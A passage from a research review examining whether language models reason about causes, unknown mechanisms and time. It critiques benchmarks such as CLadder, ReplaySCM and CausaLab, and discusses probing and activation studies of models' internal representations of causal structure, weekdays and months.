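Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions to see whether five frontier models needed them. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered scores by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. One might expect a larger drop if the models had been using the graph.

But many of the questions can be answered without the causal graph. Of the 9,866 questions, 2,400 ask only about overall chances or correlations, which are on the rung of association and can be calculated from the probabilities alone. For instance, if 30 per cent of people belong to a group in which 80 per cent fall ill, and 40 per cent of everyone else falls ill, the overall chance of illness is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, whatever the graph. In other questions, a reader can guess the missing arrows from familiar names such as "smoking" and "cancer". A model that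 filled in the most plausible graph and then calculated correctly would lose few points on a test where the graph rarely changes the answer.

A second set of deletions removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Clarke and colleagues expected scores to fall to 50 per cent, but they stayed 11 to 21 points above that. Since the models could no longer calculate the answer, they must have used something else.

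That something need not be a flaw in CLadder. Suppose a question compares two chances of recovery, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them is missing. If the visible one is 0.8, the missing one is lower with probability 0.8. Somebody who always bets on the likelier order will be right with average probability

∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 3/4

so a score of 75 per cent would be possible from one number. Questions about two independent causes need no numbers at all, and knowledge of the topic can help with the rest. The deletions show that models make informed guesses when they have to. They don't show that models guess when all the numbers are there, and scores did fall when numbers were missing.

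A third experiment gives stronger evidence of unreliability. Clarke and colleagues deleted one token at a time from questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question about an overall probability correctly every time, but almost never after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8 per cent of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100 per cent. A sound method of calculation would not produce these swings. But the model appears to have answered without reasoning first, and reasoning raises its score on questions of this type from 75 to 99 per cent. The instability may therefore be limited to answers it gives without reasoning.

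Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the program behind a test secret, or at least comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. Compared with the random forest's result, for example, a language model's score of 85 per cent on CLadder would be unimpressive.

### Chance scores on CounterBench

If the best models can reason about causes, they should do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested models on CounterBench, a set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions about variables with invented names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, which scored 52.1 per cent. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise.

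The result is odd enough to need checking. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.4 per cent of CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals right, so it seems unlikely that it would do no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on a different benchmark. Models available in early 2025 could exceed 90 per cent on CounterBench with a prompt that guided them through the reasoning. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which could explain the low scores of models without reasoning. This is less likely to explain the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, because they can work through the problem before answering.

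Errors in the stored answers could also explain the chance scores. For instance, if the stored answers didn't account for the word "not" in half of the questions, a perfect reasoner would score 50 per cent. A model would also score about 50 per cent if it gave the same answer to every question, perhaps because the prompt left out something it needed. The set that Clarke and colleagues used has 1,200 questions, while the published benchmark has about 1,000, so it may be a different version. Solving a sample by hand and counting how often each model said yes would help to distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, the chance scores are weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's causal reasoning.

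If the scores are correct, they also count against Clarke and colleagues' explanation. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, and the four language models fine-tuned on CLadder scored between 59 and 72 per cent. CLadder's surface patterns therefore help on CounterBench too. If GPT-5.6 Sol's CLadder score came from the same patterns, the model should have done better than chance on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues accept that the frontier models do not seem to use the same combination of features as the random forest.

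### Reading the answer from the activations

*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that a probe was right about 97 per cent of the time, and the models' own answers about 50 per cent, on 80 CLadder questions that contradict common sense, such as ones set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The researchers trained the probe only on ordinary stories. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

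If the probe detects the answer to the causal question, tests that look only at a model's output underestimate what the model has computed. But the probe could also be using surface features. The researchers paired each question with its reversal, such as "Did smoking cause cancer?" with "Did cancer cause smoking?", and trained the probe to distinguish the two directions. It could do this by detecting whether the names occur in the same order in the question as in the story, without any information about causes. The researchers acknowledge that the direction was partly confounded with the format of the question.

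The published scores also suggest that the probe and the models were tested on different sets of questions. The models' scores are all multiples of one eightieth, which fits a test of 80 questions. Several of the probe's scores are 0.994, which is impossible with 80 questions, because 79 right answers would give 0.988 and 80 would give 1. A score of 0.994 fits 159 right answers out of 160, which could be the 80 questions and their 80 reversals. If the tests did differ, the gap between 97 per cent and 50 per cent is much weaker evidence against the causal parrots argument than it appears.

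In one of the paper's controls, the probe did much worse on random labels. But each question and its reversal received the same random label, so this control tests whether the probe memorised particular pairs of words, not whether it used their order. In a more informative check, the researchers worded the questions in five ways, trained a probe on each wording, and applied it to the others. Average accuracy fell to 67 per cent, and some probes did no better than chance. Simple word order can't account for all of these results, but the probes depended on the wording.

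The researchers also wrote more carefully controlled questions that distinguish a direct cause from a common cause and from a mere correlation. On these, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were both right every time. When the researchers left the two most closely matched types of question out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8 per cent, far worse than guessing, while the model's own answers were still all correct. This suggests that the probe had not found the model's causal answer.

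Changing the activations gave mixed results. A direction computed from the ordinary questions and their reversals accounted for 96 per cent of the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's predictions for the two versions, so the network uses it to tell them apart. But shifting the activations along this direction did not reliably switch the model's answer between yes and no. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's activations on 42 questions it had answered wrongly with those from similar ordinary questions it had answered correctly. It then got 57 per cent right, compared with 31 per cent when the activations came from a random question. However, they replaced the activations at the end of the last layer, where the final token's activations determine the next word, so the model was just giving the other question's answer, which happened to be right for 24 of the 42.

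Accuracy still depends on the form of the question. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct causal direction from two options 99 per cent of the time, but was right only 26 per cent of the time when asked directly whether one thing caused the other. It may have tracked the causal direction in the story but relied on its ordinary beliefs for the yes-or-no answer. When given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, it correctly answered "yes" to 79 per cent of a related set of questions, up from 11 per cent, although the examples may have taught it a rule for such questions. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning on CLadder's stories that contradict common sense. It got 95.2 per cent right, so in this setting it could usually answer from the story's premises even when they conflicted with what it had learned in training.

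## Whether models can work out an unknown mechanism from experiments

A model that answers questions about smoking or blocked arteries may be drawing on its training text. Researchers can test it more strictly by inventing a mechanism, which the model can't recall because no text describes it, then showing the model the results of some experiments and checking its predictions for others. Several mechanisms usually fit the same results, so a model that has found only a pattern in them will often mispredict experiments that change a different variable.

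### Rules that must hold in new experiments

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) contains 1,300 problems of this kind, in which every variable is either 0 or 1. For example, suppose R is 0 and Y is 1 when nobody intervenes, and Y becomes 0 when an experimenter sets R to 1. The model has to write a rule for Y, and "Y = not R" reproduces both results.

Adding a third variable, Z, shows why the test needs new experiments:

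| Experiment | R | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y set to 0 (withheld from the model) | 0 | 0 | ? |

"Z = Y" and "Z = not R" both fit the first two rows. In the third row, "Z = Y" gives 0 and "Z = not R" gives 1, so at most one of them is right. A program scores the model's rules only on their predictions, by running them on withheld experiments like the one in the third row and comparing the results with those of the true mechanism.

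The real problems have six to ten variables. The program shows the model 8 to 11 tables, each with about ten rows from one experiment, and withholds eight more. In the "hidden order" version, the prompt identifies the three variables that start the process but doesn't give the causal order of the rest.

Batzoglou also compared the links in the models' answers with the true causal graph, using a measure called F1. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, recall is the share of true links that the model proposed, and

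F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a graph has ten links and a model proposes ten, nine of them correct, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The model has still missed one link and invented another, so an F1 of 0.9 is compatible with never getting a whole graph right. These are the results for 250 problems with hidden order:

| System | F1 for links | Exact set of links | Fitted every table shown | Also right on every withheld table |
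|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.891 | 28.0% | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.844 | 18.9% | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.805 | 15.6% | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.740 | 8.6% | 29.6% | 9.6% |
| Statistical search for links, then rules | – | – | 99.6% | 62.0% |
| Direct search for rules | – | – | 90.0% | 53.6% |

The last two systems are conventional programs. The better one fitted almost every table it received but solved only 62 per cent of the problems, which suggests that the tables were often consistent with more than one set of rules. 62 per cent is therefore a fairer benchmark than 100 per cent for GPT-5.4's score of 29 per cent.

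A full score doesn't guarantee that a model has found the true mechanism either. GPT-5.4 fully solved 73 problems but, judging by the published percentages, found the exact set of links in only 54 of them. In the other 19, its rules used different links and still gave the right results in every experiment.

### Finding rules and checking them

To reduce the ambiguity, Batzoglou added tables to 100 of the problems until no known alternative fitted them all. Then, whenever a language model's rules fitted every table it had seen, they also passed every withheld experiment. The models still had difficulty finding rules that fitted, and still had more difficulty when the causal order was hidden.

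The models did much better when the prompt supplied rules that fitted the tables and asked for a different set that also fitted, plus an experiment that would tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95 per cent of the hidden-order problems, compared with 11 per cent when it had to find fitting rules by itself for the same problems. GPT-5.4 went from 62 to 84 per cent. Most successful answers changed only a small part of the supplied rules, so the search was much smaller, but the results show that the models could work with an unfamiliar mechanism and design an experiment to test it.

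When the prompt also hid which variables started the process, GPT-5.4 fully solved 2 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 and 56 per cent for the conventional programs.

The comparison favours the programs, because they could try thousands of rules and check each one against the tables. The language models could reason before answering, mostly at medium effort, but they could not run code, test their rules or revise them after feedback. A model that could do so might write the conventional search program itself, so the results measure only what models can do unaided. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, and there seem to be no published ReplaySCM results for the newer models.

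Even so, GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have recited its 73 solutions from memory, because the variables had names such as X1 and X2 and a program had generated the rules at random.

### Asking questions of a hidden machine

In ReplaySCM, the experiments are chosen for the model. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose their own. The hidden mechanism was a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. For example, a machine that accepts every string with at least one b needs two states, "no b so far" and "b seen". If the letters stand for actions, identifying the machine means learning how each action changes its state, which the strictest meaning of "world model" requires.

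The model could check whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete machine. If the proposal was wrong, the model received a string that one of the two machines accepts and the other rejects. In the example, Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed a machine that accepts nothing and received the counterexample "bba". It then proposed one that accepts everything and received "aaa". Its third proposal, a machine that accepts any string containing "b", was correct.

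Larger machines were much harder. The models were allowed up to twice as many questions as the better of two standard algorithms needed. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85 per cent of the time. With eight or nine, no model succeeded more than 25 per cent of the time, while the standard algorithms always succeeded. The three models that did not use reasoning never solved a machine with four or more states. One was GPT-5.4, which Menaged and colleagues ran without reasoning to save money. In a small preliminary sample, its reasoning version seemed to perform much like the other reasoning models.

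To find out why models failed, Menaged and colleagues gave the answers each model had collected to algorithms that infer a machine from a fixed set of examples. If any algorithm found the machine, the model had enough information but failed to use it. If none did, the model had probably asked the wrong questions. Asking the wrong questions accounted for most of the weaker models' failures and a smaller share of the stronger models' failures.

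The models also repeated earlier questions and proposed machines that earlier answers had ruled out. After about 60 questions, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasted roughly a fifth of its questions in these ways. The set-up probably contributed to this. It kept the questions and answers from one step to the next but deleted the model's reasoning, so the model had to work everything out again each time. An agent that could keep notes might waste fewer questions.

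### Good predictions from the wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents experiment on invented crystals. A hidden structural causal model connects properties such as temperature and radiation to each crystal's resonance frequency. The agent receives earlier measurements, can change some properties of one crystal, and must then predict the frequency of another. It also has to write down its proposed causal graph, so the researchers can score the prediction and the graph separately.

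With six variables and only the earlier measurements, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time, but the F1 for its graph was 0.47. When it could also experiment, the F1 rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent.

The high accuracy without experiments is not very surprising, because the agent can see all the second crystal's other observable properties and needs only an equation that gives the frequency from them. Suppose the frequency is 3 plus twice the temperature plus the density. With enough measurements, the agent can find this equation whether temperature affects density or density affects temperature. But to predict what happens to the frequency when somebody changes the temperature, it has to know which affects which, and it can learn that from experiments. This is again the difference between association and intervention,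 here in data that no model could have read about before.

The agents also stopped too soon, leaving about half of their experiments unused. In failed runs, their final equations often contradicted their own data. Telling them to check their answers against the data raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48 to 60 per cent.

Tools and a better way of organising the work help too. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents investigate what makes simulated drones survive, then submit a design, which a program tests on fleets of 1,000 drones. Some scenarios include hidden confounders or misleading samples of past flights. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, reports that simple fixed rules scored 49 to 53 per cent. A win requires 75 per cent, according to the CausalGame website. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, averaged 60.5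 per cent in a basic agent framework and 67.4 per cent as coding agents. GPT-5.2 gained 13.9 points, which is a reason not to treat ReplaySCM's results without tools as the limit of what models can do.

### Simulating an environment after thousands of runs

A model that struggles to find a mechanism from a dozen experiments may still learn one from thousands. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used language models as simulators of text environments. The model reads what has happened so far and an agent's next action, such as opening a drawer, and must write what the environment would reply. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 40,000 recorded runs per environment, or 70,000 for the shopping site. The first three columns show how often the prediction matched the real reply exactly:

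| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency of long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

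For the last column, an agent completed tasks inside the fine-tuned model's simulation, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real environment. The figure is the success rate of those repeated actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation succeeded about as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

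In ALFWorld, success rates in the simulation stayed close to the real ones for new layouts and new types of room, so the fine-tuned models had not just memorised particular houses. WebShop was harder because a simulator can't predict which products a search will return. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The variety of the training data mattered, as it did with the taxi routes. In a SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs, the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which makes different mistakes, had a consistency of 0.49. This rose to 0.81 in a simulator trained on the same number of runs from four different agents. A simulator trained only on competent behaviour may be poor at predicting the results of mistakes, which are often what a user most needs to predict.

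These results show that language models can learn how an environment responds to actions. They are weaker evidence that models can work out an unknown mechanism, because the models had tens of thousands of examples and, in ALFWorld and SciWorld, a full description of the starting state. The scores without fine-tuning are also hard to interpret, because a correct prediction counts as wrong if it is worded differently from the expected answer. GPT-5 scored 13 per cent on SciWorld without examples and 49 per cent with three, and some of that gain may come from learning the expected wording.

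### Having a map and using it

Models sometimes represent the structure they need and still fail. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed fruits on a grid and gave models a random walk across it as a list, such as "apple, lime, fig", in which each fruit is next to the one before. The prompt then gave pairs of fruits two squares apart in one direction, and the model had to make the same move from another fruit. The prompt didn't show the grid, so the model had to infer it from the walk.

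Lepori and colleagues had earlier found that language models usually fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues put complete worked examples before the question, each with the fruits in different places, so the models could not copy the answers. The examples improved the performance of nine models from seven families.

The examples changed where the models kept the map and how much they used it, but did not make it more accurate. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, a probe identified which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without examples. A probe trained on activations from prompts with examples worked poorly on prompts without them. Erasing the map from the activations lowered the probability of the right answer more when the prompt contained examples, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of erasing something unrelated.

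This is direct evidence that a network can build a representation from its prompt and make little use of it. But the erasure explains only part of the improvement. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also learn shortcuts from the examples, such as ruling out unlikely candidates. Their maps also don't change over time.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for experiments. After Qwen2.5-7B had read a record of interventions, its last layer contained substantial information about the mechanism. But when the model had to choose the next intervention itself, it identified effects with an F1 of only 0.163. The second task's environment was noisier and had hidden variables, which may explain part of the gap.

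### A proof that models can't choose between similar graphs

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that failures like these are unavoidable. They claim to prove that neither fine-tuning nor examples in a prompt can make a language model reliably distinguish causal graphs that produce similar observations. They propose using questions about interventions to choose between such graphs.

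The theorem concerns systems that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If two answers have almost the same features, their scores must be almost the same too:

score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how much the two answers' features differ. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, because the description of the problem gets longer while the part that distinguishes the answers stays short. With four times as many variables, the largest possible difference in score would be a quarter as large.

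The inequality is sound, but it may not apply to real language models. It assumes "lazy" training, in which a network's features hardly change and only the weights on those features do. Networks can also learn new features, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether this would remove the obstacle. The inequality also rules out only a large difference in score, and a model can choose the right answer with a small one.

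The argument from shared text is also too broad. "Yes" and "no" follow the same long text in any yes-or-no question about a long document, so the argument implies that models would be unreliable even on questions that have nothing to do with causes. It would apply to Roy and Parbhoo's own questions about interventions too, since those prompts contain the full description of the problem.

Their main example is also flawed, because the two graphs it compares, a chain (V₁ → V₂ → V₃) and a fork (V₁ ← V₂ → V₃), imply the same correlations and independencies. No method, including a language model, could use that information to tell them apart. An experiment could distinguish them, because changing V₁ affects V₃ only in the chain.

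### When the model answers for the experiment

In Roy and Parbhoo's procedure, a language model proposes up to eight causal graphs. A program then finds the question that best distinguishes them, such as "Does V₃ change if somebody sets V₁?", and the model answers it. The program multiplies each graph's probability by 0.9 if the graph agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it does not, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Two graphs that started equally likely would have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one answer that agreed with only the first graph, and about 0.99 and 0.01 after a second such answer.

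Nobody carries out an experiment. The answers come from the same model, which has read only about correlations. If the chain and the fork are equally likely given those correlations, the model can only guess what setting V₁ would do, and repeating the question adds no information. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the answers are right more often than not. Even then it guarantees little. With eight graphs and answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives one round of questions and a success probability of at least 20 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

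The procedure did raise scores on Corr2Cause, a test in which models judge causal claims from correlations. GLM-5.1's F1 rose from 34.2 per cent when it answered directly to 93.2 per cent with the procedure. This is good evidence that breaking a problem into small questions, and having a program keep track of the answers, helps a model use what it has been told. But fine-tuning worked almost as well on these small graphs, where a fine-tuned LLaMA model with seven billion parameters scored 92.0 per cent.

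Roy and Parbhoo also report an advantage on graphs with 7 to 24 variables, where the procedure scored 86 per cent and a fine-tuned model 52 per cent. The correct answer to every question in that test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100 per cent. These results therefore can't show that the procedure finds causes in large graphs.

Other systems combine a language model with an explicit causal model and experiments whose results come from outside the language model. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes agents that keep several competing structural causal models and revise them after each experiment. These agents explained and predicted results in physics, chemistry and biology better than agents without such models, though only in simulations. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes mechanisms as explicit equations, and a statistical method chooses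 the experiments. The paper cautions that a causal model can succeed on a finite set of new experiments and still be wrong. GPT-5.4's 19 ReplaySCM solutions with different links are examples of this.

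## Whether models can reason about order, duration and change

The order of events can help to show which causal graph is right, but only if a model has worked out the order correctly. Dating events, ordering them, computing durations and tracking change each have their own shortcuts:

| Ability | Test item | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a date | In what year did the Suez Canal open? | Guess a famous year from roughly the right period |
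| Ordering events | Ada moved to Leeds after she had sold her boat. Which happened first? | Choose the event mentioned first |
| Computing a duration | A train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 01:15. How long is the journey? | Give a typical journey time |
| Tracking what is true | Mia ran the clinic until May, when Raj took over. Who ran it in April? | Choose the person mentioned last |

A question that asks when an event happened tests memory, so repeating a memorised date is a valid way to answer it. Recall can be poor in specialised fields. *LexKairos* (2026), a test of legal dates, found notable limitations in models' recall of dates connected with statutes. A model that doesn't know when two events happened may order them wrongly for that reason alone, so a good test of ordering first checks whether the model knows the dates.

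### Putting known events in order

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only those it dated correctly. They then gave it shuffled lists of these events, all from different years of the 20th century. They measured agreement with the true order by Kendall's τ, from which the share of pairs in the right order follows as (1 + τ)/2:

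| Events in the list | Lists entirely correct | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 83% |

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman stress how quickly the share of perfect lists falls, though the last column falls much more slowly. A list of 20 events has 190 pairs, so a model that gets 94 per cent of pairs right will almost never get them all right. GPT-4.1 was fairly good at identifying which events came earlier but could not reliably produce a complete timeline.

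Reasoning before answering solved this problem, at least for American presidents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high effort put every list in order, including the full list of 43 names. At minimal effort, GPT-5 failed on long lists much as GPT-4.1 had. In one case, Claude's written reasoning listed the terms of office and ruled out presidents who were not in the question. This method reduces ordering to recalling and sorting dates, which is sound but requires the model to know the dates.

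GPT-4.1 seems to have used a shortcut on the longest lists. Its τ was higher for all 43 presidents than for a random 20, but in 95 per cent of trials with the full list it added presidents who were not in the question. Reciting a familiar sequence would explain both results.

### Building a timeline from a story

Stories often give no dates. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 passages that mostly place events relative to one another. One passage, for example, mentions late in the story that an application "had actually been shortlisted in July". Models had to choose one of 13 relations for every pair of events: "before", "meets" (one event ends as the other starts), "overlaps", "starts", "during", "finishes", the reverses of these six, and "equal".

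The best of five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45 per cent of all pairs right, although always answering "before" would have scored 61 per cent. Much of the shortfall came from formatting, because the models had to write their answers as a large table, and a row with one symbol too many or too few counted as entirely missing. On the pairs the scoring program could read, DeepSeek was right 75 per cent of the time and GPT-6-Luna 73 per cent. Always answering "before" on the same pairs would have scored 59 and 62 per cent respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because more of the readable answers came from short passages.

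The models almost never identified partial overlaps correctly. They also had trouble with flashbacks. DeepSeek ordered 91 to 92 per cent of before-and-after pairs correctly when the story, the accompanying list of events, or both followed the true order. When both put the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74 per cent, and GPT-6-Luna's was 71 per cent. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored below 40 per cent whenever the list put the later event first, whatever the order of the story, so it seems to have relied mainly on the list.

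Most errors probably came from misreading individual relations rather than failing to combine them. For pairs two or more sentences apart, only 4.4 per cent of DeepSeek's errors occurred where its other answers implied the right relation. DeepSeek contradicted itself in only 0.3 per cent of pairs it answered in both directions. Its answers usually described a possible timeline, but not always the one in the story.

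Sakhawat and colleagues annotated the passages themselves and have not measured how well people do on them or how much annotators agree. In 32 passages, their annotations contradict each other. If breakfast ends when a meeting starts, and the meeting ends when lunch starts, breakfast is "before" lunch, but they labeled the relation "meets". Leaving out these passages did not change the ranking of the models.

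### How long something took

*Test of Time* (2024) was an early attempt to test understanding of temporal relations separately from arithmetic with dates. One half covers before and after, first and last, and timelines, while the other covers date sums, durations, schedules and time zones. The questions are artificial, so researchers can vary their type and the order of the facts. The models originally compared are long out of date, and recent work has examined what the benchmark's scores measure.

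Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, found that the two halves of *Test of Time* overlap more than their names suggest. Two of the eight question types in the half about relations need arithmetic, such as working out how long a relationship lasted. They trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on one half of *Test of Time*, or on the corresponding part of another benchmark, TRAM. Training raised accuracy on new questions from the same set by 7 to 23 percentage points, but changed accuracy on the matching part of the other benchmark by between −3 and +1 points.

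If training had improved a general skill with dates, it should have helped on both benchmarks. Abbood and colleagues conclude that doing well on such tests mostly depends on knowing how time usually works. But a small model can learn the patterns of one test from brief training without any change in an ability it already has, so the result is better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models' abilities.

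A system can make simple mistakes about time even when it has all the dates it needs. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, analyses 22 wrong answers to questions about time. In 12 cases, relevant information was missing. Of the other ten, seven were mistakes about duration and three were about order or wording. In one case, the system had found that someone bought shoes on 10 January and that the laces broke on 24 January, but it answered 25 days instead of 14. A small program that calculates the time between dates would have prevented this error.

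Models have less information to reason from when they aren't given dates. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models which of two tasks would take them longer to complete. GPT-5 was right on 46 per cent of 26 difficult pairs, and on only 2 of the 11 pairs chosen to be counter-intuitive, which suggests that it judged a task's duration by its complexity. However, some pairs differed by less than 5 per cent, for instance 5.63 and 5.69 seconds, and running times also depend on computers that the model can't observe. The result provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 can judge how long a war or an illness lasted.

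### What is true at a given date

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested GPT-5, a Claude model and others on documents whose contents change over time. These were the best scores when the prompt included the documents:

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Scenarios that a single provision can answer | 94% |
| Scenarios that also need temporal reasoning | 75% |
| Putting events in order | 67% |
| Open-ended questions | 61% |

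When a search tool supplied extracts instead, the best score for ordering events fell to 31 per cent because the tool missed parts of the timeline. Better reasoning alone would not fix this failure to find the evidence.

Questions with a false premise were harder still, and no model exceeded 28 per cent. Suppose a lease allowed pets until 2022, and a tenant asks what deposit it required for a dog in 2023. A model that quotes the old deposit has found a real clause but missed that it no longer applied. People who don't know that something has changed will naturally ask questions like this, and they need the model to correct the premise.

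### Circles of weekdays and months

Some of the clearest evidence about time inside language models comes from simple calendar sums. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that the activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order, and so do those for the months. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B completed 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B completed 31 and 125. GPT-2 completed only 8 and 10, although it also had the circles, so having a circle is not enough for a model to do the sums.

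Engels and colleagues tested whether the larger models use the circle by moving the starting day to another position on it and replacing the rest of that token's activations with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the models' preference towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer did.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates dates by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a circular representation of days or months. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It represents the sum by its position in cycles whose lengths suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, not in a cycle of 12.

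When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually gave the sum. For "six months after August", it answered 14, or sometimes 114, but not 2, February's number in the calendar. When they copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. The same 28 neurons helped to compute sums for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

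The model often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", but activations transferred from month questions it had got wrong still produced the right sum (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the point where it identifies the starting day or month, but the model does the addition later in the network, at the end of the question. Changing the circle can therefore affect the answer even if the model does not add by moving around it.

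### The space between Monday and Tuesday

A circle of weekdays could also represent the passage of time within a day, with Monday evening closer to Tuesday than Monday morning is. Engels and colleagues found a shift of this kind in Mistral 7B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether such shifts matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, stating the hour moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

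Gupta and colleagues then changed the activations for the day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted next. Moving the activations halfway from Wednesday towards a neighbouring day shifted the prediction by about a minute. A change of the same size along a separate direction, which distinguishes early from late, shifted it by one to two hours. The network thus uses a representation of the time of day that is almost entirely separate from the circle of days. To work out that 11 pm on Monday is two hours before 1 am on Tuesday, it would have to combine the two.

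Less is known about longer periods. GPT-2 arranges the years of the 20th century in a circle too. The probes for year of death found much more information about a person's era than about the order of deaths within it. The sum of 14 in the calendar question is a count of months, so it is one of the few known internal representations of elapsed time, but it appears only in a very simple kind of question.

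### When a story gives the effect first

A model can correctly identify the order of events and still misidentify their causes. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories built from known causal graphs. In one graph, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The story can begin with the exhibition, or it can begin by saying that the fundraiser was possible "because of" the tasting and then mention the exhibition. The causes are the same in both versions, so any difference in the answers comes from the order in which the story tells the events.

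GPT-4o did well when the stories gave causes first and much worse when they gave effects first. Asking it to reason step by step did not help much. The stories were clear, since graduate students who had not seen the graphs recovered the right causal order more than 98 per cent of the time.

To test the influence of prior knowledge, Yamin and colleagues kept the causes first and changed what they caused. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier. Did the job make her happier? In the story it did, but a model that relies on what it has learned about stress will say no. They repeated the test with causal links taken from web text, using either newly written sentences or the original ones. These are GPT-4o's percentages of right answers:

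| Sentences | Fits prior knowledge? | Asked directly | Step by step | From an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written | Yes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Newly written | No | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Original | Yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Original | No | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

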